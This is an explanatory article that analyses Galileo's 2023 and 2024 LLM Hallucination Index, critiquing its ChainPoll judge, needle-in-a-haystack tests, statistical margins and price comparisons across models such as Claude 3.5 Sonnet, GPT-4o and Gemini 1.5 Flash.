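# Galileo's 2024 Hallucination Index: 22 language models tested on short, medium and long documents

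## The first index of 2023 and the automated judge behind it

The LLM Hallucination Index ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how prone they are to making things up. Galileo, a San Francisco company that sells software for testing such models, first published it in November 2023 with 11 models and again in July 2024 with 22. The second edition, subtitled "RAG Special", covers only tasks in which a model answers from text in its prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in that edition. A language model marked the answers in both editions, so the ranking's value depends on how well that automated judge works.

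Researchers distinguish open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, from closed-domain hallucinations, which are statements that the text supplied to the model does not support, whether or not they are true. Suppose a prompt contains a paragraph that gives the Eiffel Tower's location and opening year but not its builder, and the user asks whose company built it. The answer "Gustave Eiffel's" is correct, but it is a closed-domain hallucination because the model took it from memory. A firm whose chatbot should answer only from the firm's own contracts or manuals has reason to worry about these answers, because nobody can trace them to a document.

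Models commonly receive such text through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* (2024) briefly describes the process. A developer cuts documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a database. The system converts each question the same way, fetches the chunks that match it best, and adds them to the prompt with the question. Prompt length is measured in tokens, the unit in which models process text and vendors charge, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The models in the 2024 edition had context windows ranging from 4,000 to 2 million tokens.

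Former product and engineering leaders from Apple, Google and Uber founded Galileo, which launched in 2022 with tools for improving machine-learning data. By September 2023, according to AIwire's *Galileo Introduces LLM Studio* (2023), a company press release, it was selling a platform with three modules. Prompt helped teams compare prompts, Fine-Tune helped them find training data that held a model back, and Monitor tracked the cost, speed and hallucinations of a running application. All three drew on Galileo's own store of metrics. The index therefore graded other companies' models with a measure that Galileo had on sale, and it advertised the measure as much as it informed buyers of models. (Cisco announced on 9 April 2026 that it was buying the company, as SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Galileo to strengthen Splunk’s agentic monitoring capabilities* (2026) reported, and has since completed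 the purchase.)

### How ChainPoll grades an answer

*ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) described the grading method of the same name two weeks before the first index appeared. Both authors worked at Galileo, and Sanyal is one of its founders. A program sends the answer being tested to a second language model, the judge, along with the documents if the grading is closed-domain. Following a detailed prompt, the judge writes out its reasoning step by step before giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contains a hallucination. The program repeats the same request several times, typically five. Because the judge's output is partly random, its reasoning differs each time and may lead to different verdicts. The score is the share of "yes" verdicts.

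The index reverses the scale of the 2023 paper, where a high score means a likely hallucination. Context adherence, as Galileo's *Context Adherence Plus* defines it, is the share of polls with the verdict that the documents support the answer. If four of five polls end in "supported" and one in "not supported", context adherence is 4/5 = 0.8. The same answer gets 1/5 = 0.2 on the 2023 paper's scale.

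In *ChainPoll*, a product documentation page, Galileo argues that polling the judge repeatedly helps because valid arguments all lead to the right answer while faulty ones scatter. The idea comes from a technique for mathematics problems, where a wrong argument can end at any number. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the argument for polling is weaker here. Averaging also removes only the judge's random errors. If the judge misreads a certain kind of table every time, all five polls will repeat the error. Friel and Sanyal had better evidence for asking for yes-or-no judgments rather than marks out of ten, since the yes-or-no judgments worked better in their early experiments even with a single poll.

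Galileo then averages the scores over the answers in each dataset, and those averages over the datasets in each task. Two models that would serve customers quite differently can therefore both score 0.8. The judge might unanimously reject one in five of the first model's answers, while for the second, one in five of its verdicts on every answer might be a rejection.

The published examples in Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* (2023) include single answers with scores of 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99, but averaging five yes-or-no verdicts can produce only multiples of 0.2. Galileo must have collected far more verdicts for these answers or combined the results in some other way. A diagram in the 2024 report shows word probabilities passing through the system along with the verdicts, which may explain the finer scores.

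### Galileo's tests of its own judge

Testing an automated judge requires answers already known to contain hallucinations or be free of them. Friel and Sanyal considered 15 datasets and kept four, which they named RealHall. They thought much earlier work was too easy because it used the output of old models whose errors were crude. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, found hallucinations in 20% of the summaries in one popular benchmark, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same documents.

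Two of the four datasets test for closed-domain hallucination. In COVID-QA the model answers questions about Covid-19 from four retrieved passages. In DROP it has to reason over a passage, for example by finding two numbers and subtracting one from the other. The other two, TriviaQA and the opening prompts of Open Assistant (a collection of conversations written to train a chatbot), supply no documents and test for false claims about the world. GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, wrote most of the answers and served as the judge.

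AUROC measured how well each detector worked. It is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random sound one, and guessing scores 0.5. ChainPoll scored 0.781 across the four datasets and 0.789 on the two closed-domain datasets. The next best method overall, SelfCheck-BertScore, scored 0.673. It asks the original model the same question about 20 more times and treats disagreement among the replies as a sign of hallucination.

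| Dataset | Source of the correct labels | ChainPoll | ChainPoll with a plain reasoning prompt | SelfCheck-BertScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA (closed-domain) | GPT-4 | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| DROP (closed-domain) | Word overlap with the answer key | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| Open Assistant (open-domain) | People | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| TriviaQA (open-domain) | GPT-4 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 |

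The wording of the prompt evidently matters a great deal. On DROP, polling the judge five times with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning barely beat chance, and the detailed prompt accounts for nearly all of ChainPoll's success there.

People labelled only the Open Assistant answers. Friel and Sanyal found that GPT-4 disagreed with these annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another, so they used GPT-4 alone to label COVID-QA and TriviaQA. For DROP, they compared each answer with the answer key and counted it as sound if the two shared any words. The closed-domain figure of 0.789, the one relevant to a RAG index, therefore involves no human judgment of whether a text supports an answer. It shows that GPT-3.5, with a good prompt and five tries, can come fairly close to GPT-4's labels and to an answer key. ChainPoll scored lowest on the one dataset with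 human labels, but every rival did poorly there too, and long open-ended replies are probably harder to judge.

Galileo itself published a harder test of ChainPoll in June 2024. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) presented a small, fast detector meant to replace ChainPoll in live systems, and compared the two on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 RAG answers labeled by human experts. The comparison used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the method flags). ChainPoll with GPT-3.5 had a precision of 54.8% and a recall of 40.6%. Its F1 of 46.7 was the lowest of nine methods. Asking GPT-3.5 once, with a simple prompt, gave an F1 of 52.9.

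The single prompt caught 92.3% of hallucinations, but only 37.1% of the answers it flagged contained one. Most of ChainPoll's shortfall came from a task in which models turn structured data into prose. On question answering, which is what the index tests, ChainPoll scored 40.5 against 30.8 for the single prompt and came fifth of the nine, but it missed about half of the hallucinated answers. On a second test set, where GPT-4-turbo supplied the labels, Belyi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.74 for ChainPoll and 0.66 for the single prompt. The two measures can't be converted into each other, but ChainPoll's standing was clearly better where another OpenAI model had supplied the labels.

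### The judge of 2024

For the second edition Galileo replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, a stronger model. Galileo's *Methodology* page and the 2024 report both give an AUROC of 0.86 for the new combination, an apparent gain of 0.08 over the original paper. Other figures in the table make that gain doubtful. Random guessing is listed at 0.60, but its expected AUROC is 0.5 whatever the mix of sound and hallucinated answers. Rival methods also improved, which a new judge for ChainPoll cannot have caused. One that estimates a model's uncertainty from its word probabilities rose from 0.550 to 0.77. Galileo may have changed the data or the labels, or the column may show another measure, such as accuracy, on which guessing can reach 0.60 when one kind of answer is more common. ChainPoll's lead over random guessing shrank slightly, from 0.281 to 0.26.

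Galileo also claims an "85% correlation with human feedback" for ChainPoll, without naming the data or the kind of correlation. It had claimed 87% accuracy for the first edition, according to AIwire's *Galileo Unveils Hallucination Index for LLMs, Promising Enhanced Accuracy and Reliability* (2023), another press release. Galileo's *Context Adherence* page later reported a more specific result, an F1 of 0.90 against human experts on an internal RAG dataset. The judge in that test was GPT-4.1, however, so the score does not show how well GPT-4o judged responses in 2024. Independent evidence on GPT-4o as a judge is less favorable.

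Galileo used DROP both to validate the judge and to rank the models. Checking a judge on the material it will mark is reasonable, but Friel and Sanyal put considerable effort into the prompt, and if they refined it on DROP, the 0.794 overstates how well the judge would do on new questions. Good performance on DROP is also weak evidence that the judge works well on the other datasets in the ranking.

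### The November 2023 edition

The first index tested 11 models on three tasks: answering questions from memory, answering questions from supplied documents, and writing long-form text. Four models came from OpenAI, and the other seven were open models, whose weights anyone can download. Galileo used the public datasets TruthfulQA and TriviaQA for the first task, NarrativeQA, DROP, MS MARCO and HotpotQA for the second, and Open Assistant for the third. It graded the answers from documents with context adherence, and the other two tasks with Correctness, a related metric that checks for false claims about the world.

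| Model | Questions from memory | Questions from documents | Long-form text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Falcon-40b-instruct | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MPT-7b-instruct | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 came first on all three tasks. On the task with documents in the prompt, it led GPT-3.5 by 0.01, too little to mean much given the judge's error rate, and Galileo sensibly recommended the cheaper GPT-3.5. Zephyr-7b, an open model from Hugging Face, scored 0.71 on the same task and beat Llama-2-70b, which is ten times its size.

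Some features of the set-up may have biased the rankings. Galileo ran models in a compressed form that stores each weight in four bits, which can reduce accuracy. It could compress only the open models, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. If Galileo ran ChainPoll as the paper describes, GPT-3.5 also graded three versions of itself. NarrativeQA was an odder choice. Friel and Sanyal had rejected it for RealHall as noisy and too easy, after GPT-4 marked 12% of the dataset's own reference answers as hallucinated. Two weeks later, Galileo used it to help rank models.

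The Correctness scores also have a weakness, because the judge has no document to check answers against and has to rely on its own knowledge. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", GPT-4 answered "Mozart" and received a score of 0.99, but the melody is an older French song on which Mozart wrote variations.

### Why the second edition is about RAG

Galileo's *Introducing the Hallucination Index*, written by Sheth, Sanyal and Chatterji in 2023, made three objections to existing rankings, one of which was that benchmarks ignored the effect of supplied text. By the following summer, RAG had become "the leading method for building AI solutions", as Bhavsar wrote for the company in *LLM Hallucination Index*. Context windows had grown too. With a small window, the search step has to find exactly the right passage, whereas a large one lets a developer paste in a chapter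 or a whole book and rely less on the search, provided the model still finds the answer and keeps to it. Galileo wanted to know whether models could do that, and whether closed models, available only through their developers' services, deserved their reputation for doing it better.

In AIwire's *Galileo Releases New Hallucination Index Revealing Growing Intensity in LLM Arms Race* (2024), chief executive Vikram Chatterji gave a further reason for the change. He said that existing benchmarks often reflected academic uses, while companies needed tests in which a model has to work from retrieved data. Four of the six datasets in the new short-context test were still public research benchmarks. With the change of subject, Galileo dropped the two tasks without documents, and with them the Correctness metric. This gave the judge a firmer basis for its scores, since it could now check each answer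 against a text. None of the 11 model versions from 2023 reappeared among the 22, and the judge and part of the data had changed, so the rise from GPT-4's 0.76 in 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.97 on short documents in 2024 does not measure how much models improved.

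## The July 2024 tests at three context lengths

The 2024 edition tested only the answering step of RAG. SiliconANGLE's *Midrange and open-source large language models earn top marks* (2024) explained that each prompt held a question and a text containing the answer. The scores therefore exclude errors caused by fetching the wrong passages. They also don't measure whether a model says that the text doesn't answer the question when a search finds nothing useful.

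Galileo chose the 22 models from leaderboards, industry surveys and popular model collections, and classed 10 as closed and 12 as open. They came from nine developers. Their published sizes ranged from 1.5 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B to 480 billion for Snowflake's Arctic. Testing took two months.

The short test used texts under 5,000 tokens, or a few pages. The medium test used texts of 5,000 to 25,000 tokens, about a book chapter, and the long test used texts of 40,000 to 100,000 tokens, about a whole book. The table gives some of the main scores, with a dash where Galileo did not run the test.

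| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 0.95 | 1.0 | – |
| Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 0.95 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 0.84 | – | – |
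| Gemma-7B (Google) | 0.65 | – | – |

Galileo ran all 22 models on the short test, 15 on the medium one and seven on the long one. Most of the models left out had context windows too small for the longer texts. Both Llama-3 models, for instance, could process only 8,000 tokens. But Gemini 1.0 Pro and Qwen2-1.5B were left out of the medium test even though Galileo listed both with windows of 32,000 tokens. Galileo also could not test Qwen2-72B on the long texts and did not explain why. It classed all seven models in the long test as closed.

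### The short test

The short test drew on six datasets. Galileo had already used DROP to validate its judge. One example appears on Galileo's *A Ranking & Evaluation Framework For LLM Hallucinations*, a results page that the company later updated with newer models. A census passage gives 94.5 males for every 100 females aged 18 and over, and the model has to infer that females are the larger group. MS MARCO, from Microsoft, pairs queries with paragraphs labeled for relevance. HotpotQA has questions on Wikipedia articles that require the model to combine several documents. ConvFinQA requires chains of calculations within a conversation about finance.

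The other two datasets are Galileo's own. Nobody outside the company can inspect them, and the appendix gives separate results only for the four public datasets. The final score is the mean of the dataset means, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. If the two private datasets counted equally in that mean, they made up a third of every short-test score.

The public datasets have a different weakness, in that a model may have already seen their questions in training. Galileo explains on its methodology page that it avoided standard datasets in the longer tests because of this risk, which it calls "test leakage". DROP, MS MARCO, HotpotQA and ConvFinQA all carry it. A model that remembers the answer to a HotpotQA question will usually give the answer that the text also supports, so the judge can't distinguish a remembered answer from one the model found in the text.

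Context adherence also does not require an answer to be correct. A reply that repeats a true but irrelevant sentence from the passage should in principle score 1. In practice, most supported answers to a simple question will also be correct, but the distinction matters when comparing these scores with those for longer texts, where Galileo applied a different rule.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus tied at 0.97, and Galileo named Sonnet the winner because it cost less. Galileo also named Cohere's Command R+ the worst closed model because of its price. Command R+ scored 0.86, while GPT-3.5 and one of Google's Gemini models scored 0.84 but cost less. Among the open models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B tied at 0.95, and Gemma-7B scored 0.65, the lowest in the 7-billion-parameter class.

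### How the needle tests worked

Galileo used a needle test for the medium and long texts. This test hides one passage containing the answer in a long text and asks the model for the answer. The method dates from 2023, when Kamradt tried it on GPT-4. In his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, he describes placing a fact at 15 depths in documents of 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4's recall began to decline in the longer documents when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down.

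For its version, Galileo cut text from a company's recent filings into chunks, picked one chunk as the needle and wrote a question that this chunk answers. It then assembled other chunks into a text of the required length, put the needle at the start and asked the question. It asked again after moving the needle down by one twentieth of the text, and repeated this until it had tried 20 positions. The positions were 500 tokens apart in a 10,000-token text and 5,000 tokens apart in a 100,000-token text.

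The medium test repeated this at 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 tokens, with 20 trials at each length, or 100 per model. The long test used 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 tokens, or 80 trials per model. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead reports 20 runs in each of the three tests, or 60 in total. Galileo's own description, which lists the positions for two of the lengths, is the better source.

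Galileo set several conditions to isolate the effect of length. All the text had to come from one domain, so that the needle would not stand out as the only sentence about its subject. The model had to be able to answer correctly when the text was short. The answer could not be an old, well-known fact that a model might remember from training. Only the needle's position changed between trials. These controls are sensible, but they also make the task easy by design. If every model can answer the question from a short text, the test measures only how much accuracy drops as the text gets longer.

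Galileo describes its source material as "very recent 10k documents of a company". These are evidently the annual reports that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator on Form 10-K. On the project's code page, the phrase became "10,000 recent documents of a company". This makes the test sound far larger than it was, since a 100,000-token prompt would have room for only ten tokens from each of 10,000 documents.

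### A worked example: staff turnover at NVIDIA

Galileo's published examples for both tests come from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *2024 annual report* (2024) contains the needle in a passage on recruiting and keeping staff: "In fiscal year 2024, our overall turnover rate was 2.7%." Judging from the replies, the question was what percentage of employees had left that year. The surrounding text covered other company matters, such as export controls on chips.

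In the medium test Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 2.7% and cited the document in which it had found the figure. Another reply stated that the documents did not provide the information. In the long test Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2.7%, while Mistral Large gave 5.3%. (Galileo's July report lists Mistral Large with a window of only 32,000 tokens, so that answer probably comes from a newer version that the company tested later.)

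The 5.3% figure matches the turnover rate that NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives for fiscal 2023. Mistral Large may have learned it in training, in which case the answer is a closed-domain hallucination, even though the number was correct for the previous year. Or Galileo's text may have included the previous year's report, since the company writes of "documents" in the plural. In that case, the model would have taken the rate from the wrong year's report, and a judge that checked only whether the text supported a turnover rate of 5.3% might have passed the answer.

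Galileo's rule for the needle tests would catch the error either way, because the judge looked for the relevant answer in the response. But the rule gives the same failing mark to 5.3% and to the reply that no information was found. The second reply is mistaken about the documents, but it invents nothing, and a user who receives it knows to look elsewhere, unlike one who receives 5.3%.

The medium and long scores therefore measure how often a model found a fact, rather than how often it made one up. A model that answered 70% of the questions correctly and said it didn't know the rest would score 0.70, and so would one that invented an answer every time it failed. That difference may matter more than the score to a firm choosing a model to answer customers. Galileo also says it graded every dataset with ChainPoll, but doesn't explain how it combined that method with the check for the right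 answer.

### Results on the longer texts

Every model scored at least 0.94 on the medium test. Seven closed models reached 1.0: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Command R+, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The open model Qwen2-72B also scored 1.0. The lowest closed score was Claude 3 Haiku's 0.96, and the lowest open score was Mistral-7B's 0.94, or about four and six failures in 100 trials.

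Scores varied more on the long test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored 1.0 again, but Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to 0.92. Galileo reports that Flash had trouble only at 80,000 tokens. If it passed every trial at the other three lengths, it must have scored about 0.7 at 80,000, or six failures in 20. Length alone can't explain why it would fail there but not at 100,000 tokens. Something in the text that Galileo assembled at 80,000 tokens may have contributed.

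Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70, or about 24 failures in 80 trials. Galileo found that the model struggled beyond 60,000 tokens. If nearly all the failures occurred there, Haiku missed the answer in more than half of its trials at the two longest context lengths. This is the most useful result of the long test, because it is far too large to be noise and a buyer could not have guessed it from the 200,000-token window Anthropic advertised.

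The high scores in the middle band do not support Galileo's broader conclusion that medium lengths "appear to be the sweet spot for most LLMs". *Models Ranked for Hallucinations* asked whether developers should give models more context than they seem to need, but the scores don't support that idea either. The short test required models to do arithmetic and combine documents, while the medium test required them to find one stated fact. Command R+ rose from 0.86 to 1.0 between the two, but the medium task was easier and had a different marking rule. The lineup also changed, with weak performers such as Gemma-7B absent from the medium test. Testing whether 20,000 tokens suit a model better than 2,000 would require the same questions at both lengths. The needle design allows such comparisons within each test, and there the models with perfect scores showed no effect of length.

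### Chain-of-Note prompting

Galileo also ran the longer tests with a second kind of prompt, based on *Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a model write a short note on each retrieved document before answering. If a document answers the question directly, the model uses it. If the document offers only background, the model combines it with information from its training. If the documents are irrelevant and the model can't answer from its training, it replies "unknown".

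The average gains in that paper were small. Across three sets of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary prompting, 64.4% when it was simply asked to reason step by step, and 65.7% with notes. Yu and colleagues saw larger effects in harder conditions with a smaller model they had trained to write notes. Writing notes raised its accuracy by 7.9 points when the retrieved documents were noisy, and raised the share of questions it declined to answer about events after its training by 10.5 points.

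In Galileo's medium test, Chain-of-Note raised the scores of Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Databricks' DBRX "by a few points". Each point is one answer out of 100, and Haiku had only about four failures to correct. Models already at 1.0 had no room to improve. The test was also poorly suited to showing the technique's benefits, because every text contained the answer and Galileo's rule marked "unknown" as a failure. Chain-of-Note also does not fully fit the purpose of the index, because it allows a model to fill gaps from its own knowledge, which the index counts as hallucination.

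### How much the scores can bear

A model with a perfect score may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score. For more than about 30 trials, this rate is close to 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" to medical researchers who might be tempted to call a drug safe because they saw no side effects in a trial.

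By the rule, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% on the medium test, which had 100 trials, and nearly 4% on the long test, which had 80. A single length, such as 100,000 tokens, had only 20 trials, and the exact formula puts the limit there at about 14%. A model that fails one time in seven would still pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

Even those limits are too generous, because the trials were not independent. Twenty samples at 20 positions allow only one question at each length, and the published examples from the medium and long tests use the same question. All 180 trials may therefore have tested whether models could find one sentence about staff turnover. We can learn a fair amount from them about how position and length affect a model's ability to find that sentence, but very little about how it would handle a different fact, a table or a badly worded question.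 *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024), which ran needle tests on nine models, found that one such test does not always represent a model's general ability to retrieve information.

The short test had more varied questions, but Galileo did not publish how many, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for its scores. Some of the questions were also probably related, because DROP has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024) measured this effect in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, using models from Anthropic, where he worked. The standard error on DROP, a measure of how far a score might move with a fresh set of questions, was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a threefold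 increase means the dataset held about a ninth as much information as its size suggested.

One of the five trends Galileo announced was "Anthropic outperforms OpenAI". The company wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had beaten GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, "especially in shorter context scenarios". The two Claude models led GPT-4o only on the short texts, where they each scored 0.97 and GPT-4o scored 0.96. All three scored 1.0 on the medium and long texts. Because the scores are rounded, the actual gap on the short texts could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.02.

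By Miller's formulas, a difference of 0.01 at this level would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only with about 2,600 questions, assuming that each answer scored either 0 or 1 and the questions were independent. Both models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so comparing them question by question would reduce the number needed, to about 1,300 if their results had a correlation of 0.5. The test would need more questions if some were related, and adding questions would not remove the judge's systematic errors.

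The lead over GPT-3.5, at 0.13, is much larger and probably real. But GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's older and cheaper model, so we learn little about the two companies by comparing it with Anthropic's best. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's cheap model, beat GPT-3.5 by 0.08 on short texts but finished 0.30 behind GPT-4o on long ones, so Anthropic had both the joint best and the worst closed model in the long test.

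## Galileo's conclusions on open models, size and price

The first trend Galileo lists is "Open source is quickly closing the gap", and the short test gives this some support. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B both scored 0.95, 0.02 behind the two leading Claude models and ahead of five models that Galileo classed as closed. By Miller's formulas, a difference of 0.02 becomes significant with about 740 independent questions, so the Claude models' lead may well be real. On the medium test, Qwen2-72B tied with seven closed models at 1.0.

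Whether open models are catching up with closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. On questions with documents in the 2023 index, GPT-4 scored 0.76 and Zephyr-7b, the leading open model, scored 0.71. In 2024 the closed and open scores were 0.97 and 0.95, so the gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.02. But there is less room for a gap when scores are close to 1. The gap can also be measured by comparing how far each score fell short of 1. In 2023 the open model's shortfall was about a fifth larger than GPT-4's (0.29 against 0.24), and in 2024 the open shortfall was two thirds larger than the closed one (0.05 against 0.03). By that measure the open models fell further behind. Neither calculation is firm, because Galileo changed the models, the judge and some of the data between editions.

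In VentureBeat's *Open source AI narrows gap with tech giants, new benchmark reveals*, Chatterji recalled that in October 2023 "the first five or six were all closed source API models". The 2023 edition had only four closed models, so he must have misremembered. Closed models took the top three places in both the 2023 test with documents and the 2024 short test.

### The missing open models in the long test

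Galileo had no results for any model it called open on texts of 40,000 tokens or more. It still named Qwen2-72B the best open model overall, partly because of its 128,000-token context window, which Galileo had been unable to test beyond 25,000 tokens. Other researchers did test open models on longer texts that year. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* covered 20 open and commercial models on texts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Meta released Llama 3.1, which also had a 128,000-token window, six days before Galileo published its ranking.

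One of the seven models in the long test was in fact open in the sense that anyone could download its weights. Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+* calls the model an "open weights research release" and gives its size as 104 billion parameters. Galileo's own list of models includes that figure, while the size column reads "NA" for every other closed model. The licence, CC-BY-NC, rules out commercial use, so a company that wanted the model in a product still had to come to terms with Cohere. That may be why Galileo called it closed, though the report doesn't explain the label. (Cohere has since relaxed its terms: Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+*, for a model of May 2026, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.)

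Counting Command R+ as open would leave nine closed models and 13 open ones. It would also put one open model in the long test, where the appendix to Galileo's report implies a score of 0.95. That is better than Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.92 and far better than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.70, but below the four models with perfect scores. The best open score on the short test would still be 0.95, since Command R+ scored 0.86 there. One model is weak evidence about open models in general, but its result shows that an open model could find a fact in a book-length text about as reliably as a closed model that Galileo recommended.

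The score of 0.86 may also slightly understate Command R+'s ability. Cohere trained it to answer from short document snippets, typically 100 to 400 words long, in a particular template, and warns that departing from the template may reduce performance. Galileo used each model's own prompt format but added the documents "with a simple format for all tasks". If that format replaced Cohere's template, it may have lowered the model's score.

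### The training-data explanation

Galileo wrote that closed models perform best "thanks to proprietary training data". In its announcement of the index, the company had called this an assumption it wanted to test. The tests could show whether closed models scored higher, but not whether training data was the reason. To find that out, Galileo would have needed to compare models that differed in their data but were alike in size, design and later tuning, and developers of closed models disclose almost none of this information.

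The explanation is also less obvious for this task than for a quiz, because every prompt contained the answer and a model had little need of facts that only its developer had. Private examples of people answering questions from documents could still have helped, as could more computing power or more careful tuning. Open models can also have unreleased training data. Meta and Alibaba released the weights of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not the text they trained them on. AI News (2024) nevertheless repeated the explanation as fact in its article on the index.

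### Model size

"Larger is not always better" was another of the five trends, and Galileo's main example was Gemini 1.5 Flash. Chatterji told VentureBeat that Flash was "an absolute revelation for us because it outperformed larger models". Google has never published Flash's size, so outsiders can't tell whether it is smaller than Command R+ or the other models it beat. Its low price and Google's description of it as lightweight suggest that it is smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Pro beat it on the long test by 1.0 to 0.92. The report also cites the release of two small models, GPT-4o-mini and SmolLM, but Galileo didn't include either in the index.

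The open models provide better evidence because their sizes are public. On the short test Llama-3-8B scored 0.89 and beat Snowflake's Arctic, which has 60 times as many parameters. It also beat Command R+, which has 13 times as many. Gemma-7B, at almost the same size as Llama-3-8B, scored 0.65. Differences between developers clearly mattered more here than the number of parameters. (The comparison with Arctic exaggerates the point somewhat. Arctic is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case about 17 billion of the 480 billion.)

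Within a family, however, the larger model did better. Llama-3-70B scored 0.95 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.89, so the larger model was less than half as far from a perfect score. On the medium test, Qwen2-72B made no errors in 100 trials and Qwen2-7B made about four. Buyers therefore can't rely on size to compare models from different developers, but they can expect the larger version of the same model to be more faithful and decide whether the difference is worth the price.

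### What a failure has to cost

Galileo listed Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.35 per million prompt tokens and $1.05 per million response tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 and $15. Chatterji told VentureBeat that Sonnet's users would pay "at least like 15 to 20x more", but at the listed prices Sonnet was 8.6 times as expensive for prompts and 14.3 times for responses. The prompt ratio matters more in RAG because the prompt includes the documents, which are usually much longer than the answer.

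Suppose a firm sends 1,000 queries, each with 100,000 tokens of text, and receives answers of 200 tokens. It pays for 100 million prompt tokens and 200,000 response tokens. At Flash's prices of $0.35 per million prompt tokens and $1.05 per million response tokens, the total cost is about $35. The table repeats this calculation for six models from the long test and treats each score as the share of queries that succeed.

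| Model | Price per million tokens, prompt / response | Cost of 1,000 long queries | Long-test score | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 / $1.25 | $25 | 0.70 | 300 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.35 / $1.05 | $35 | 0.92 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 / $15 | $303 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $3.50 / $10.50 | $352 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $5 / $15 | $503 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $15 / $75 | $1,515 | 1.0 | 0 |

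Sonnet costs about $268 more than Flash and avoids roughly 80 failures, so it is worth the extra money if each failure costs the firm more than about $3.35. A wrong figure in advice to a client would easily cost that much, but a wrong label on an old email probably wouldn't. In *Best LLMs for RAG*, a guide on Galileo's site, Bhavsar similarly recommended Flash for heavy use where "a small margin of error is acceptable", but he didn't put a price on the errors.

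The threshold is a very rough estimate, because Flash failed about six of its 80 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 16%. Even if Sonnet never fails, the break-even cost could be anywhere from about $1.70 to $9.60 per failure. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test used one question repeatedly. All of Flash's failures came at 80,000 tokens, so the test provides no direct evidence that Flash would fail at the 100,000 tokens in this example.

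Claude 3 Haiku is the cheapest model in the table but probably the worst value. Choosing it over Flash saves $10 and adds about 220 failures, a saving of less than five cents per additional failure.

The calculation changes with shorter texts. At 25,000 tokens per query, the top of the medium range, Flash would cost $9 and Sonnet $78. Both scored 1.0, so Galileo's results give no reason to pay the extra $69. At 2,000 tokens per query, Flash would cost about $0.91 and Sonnet about $9. Sonnet scored 0.03 higher on the short test, which would mean about 30 fewer failures for an extra $8, or 27 cents each. Flash won the value award on the short test too, but most firms would lose more than 27 cents from a wrong answer, so Sonnet looks like the better buy there.

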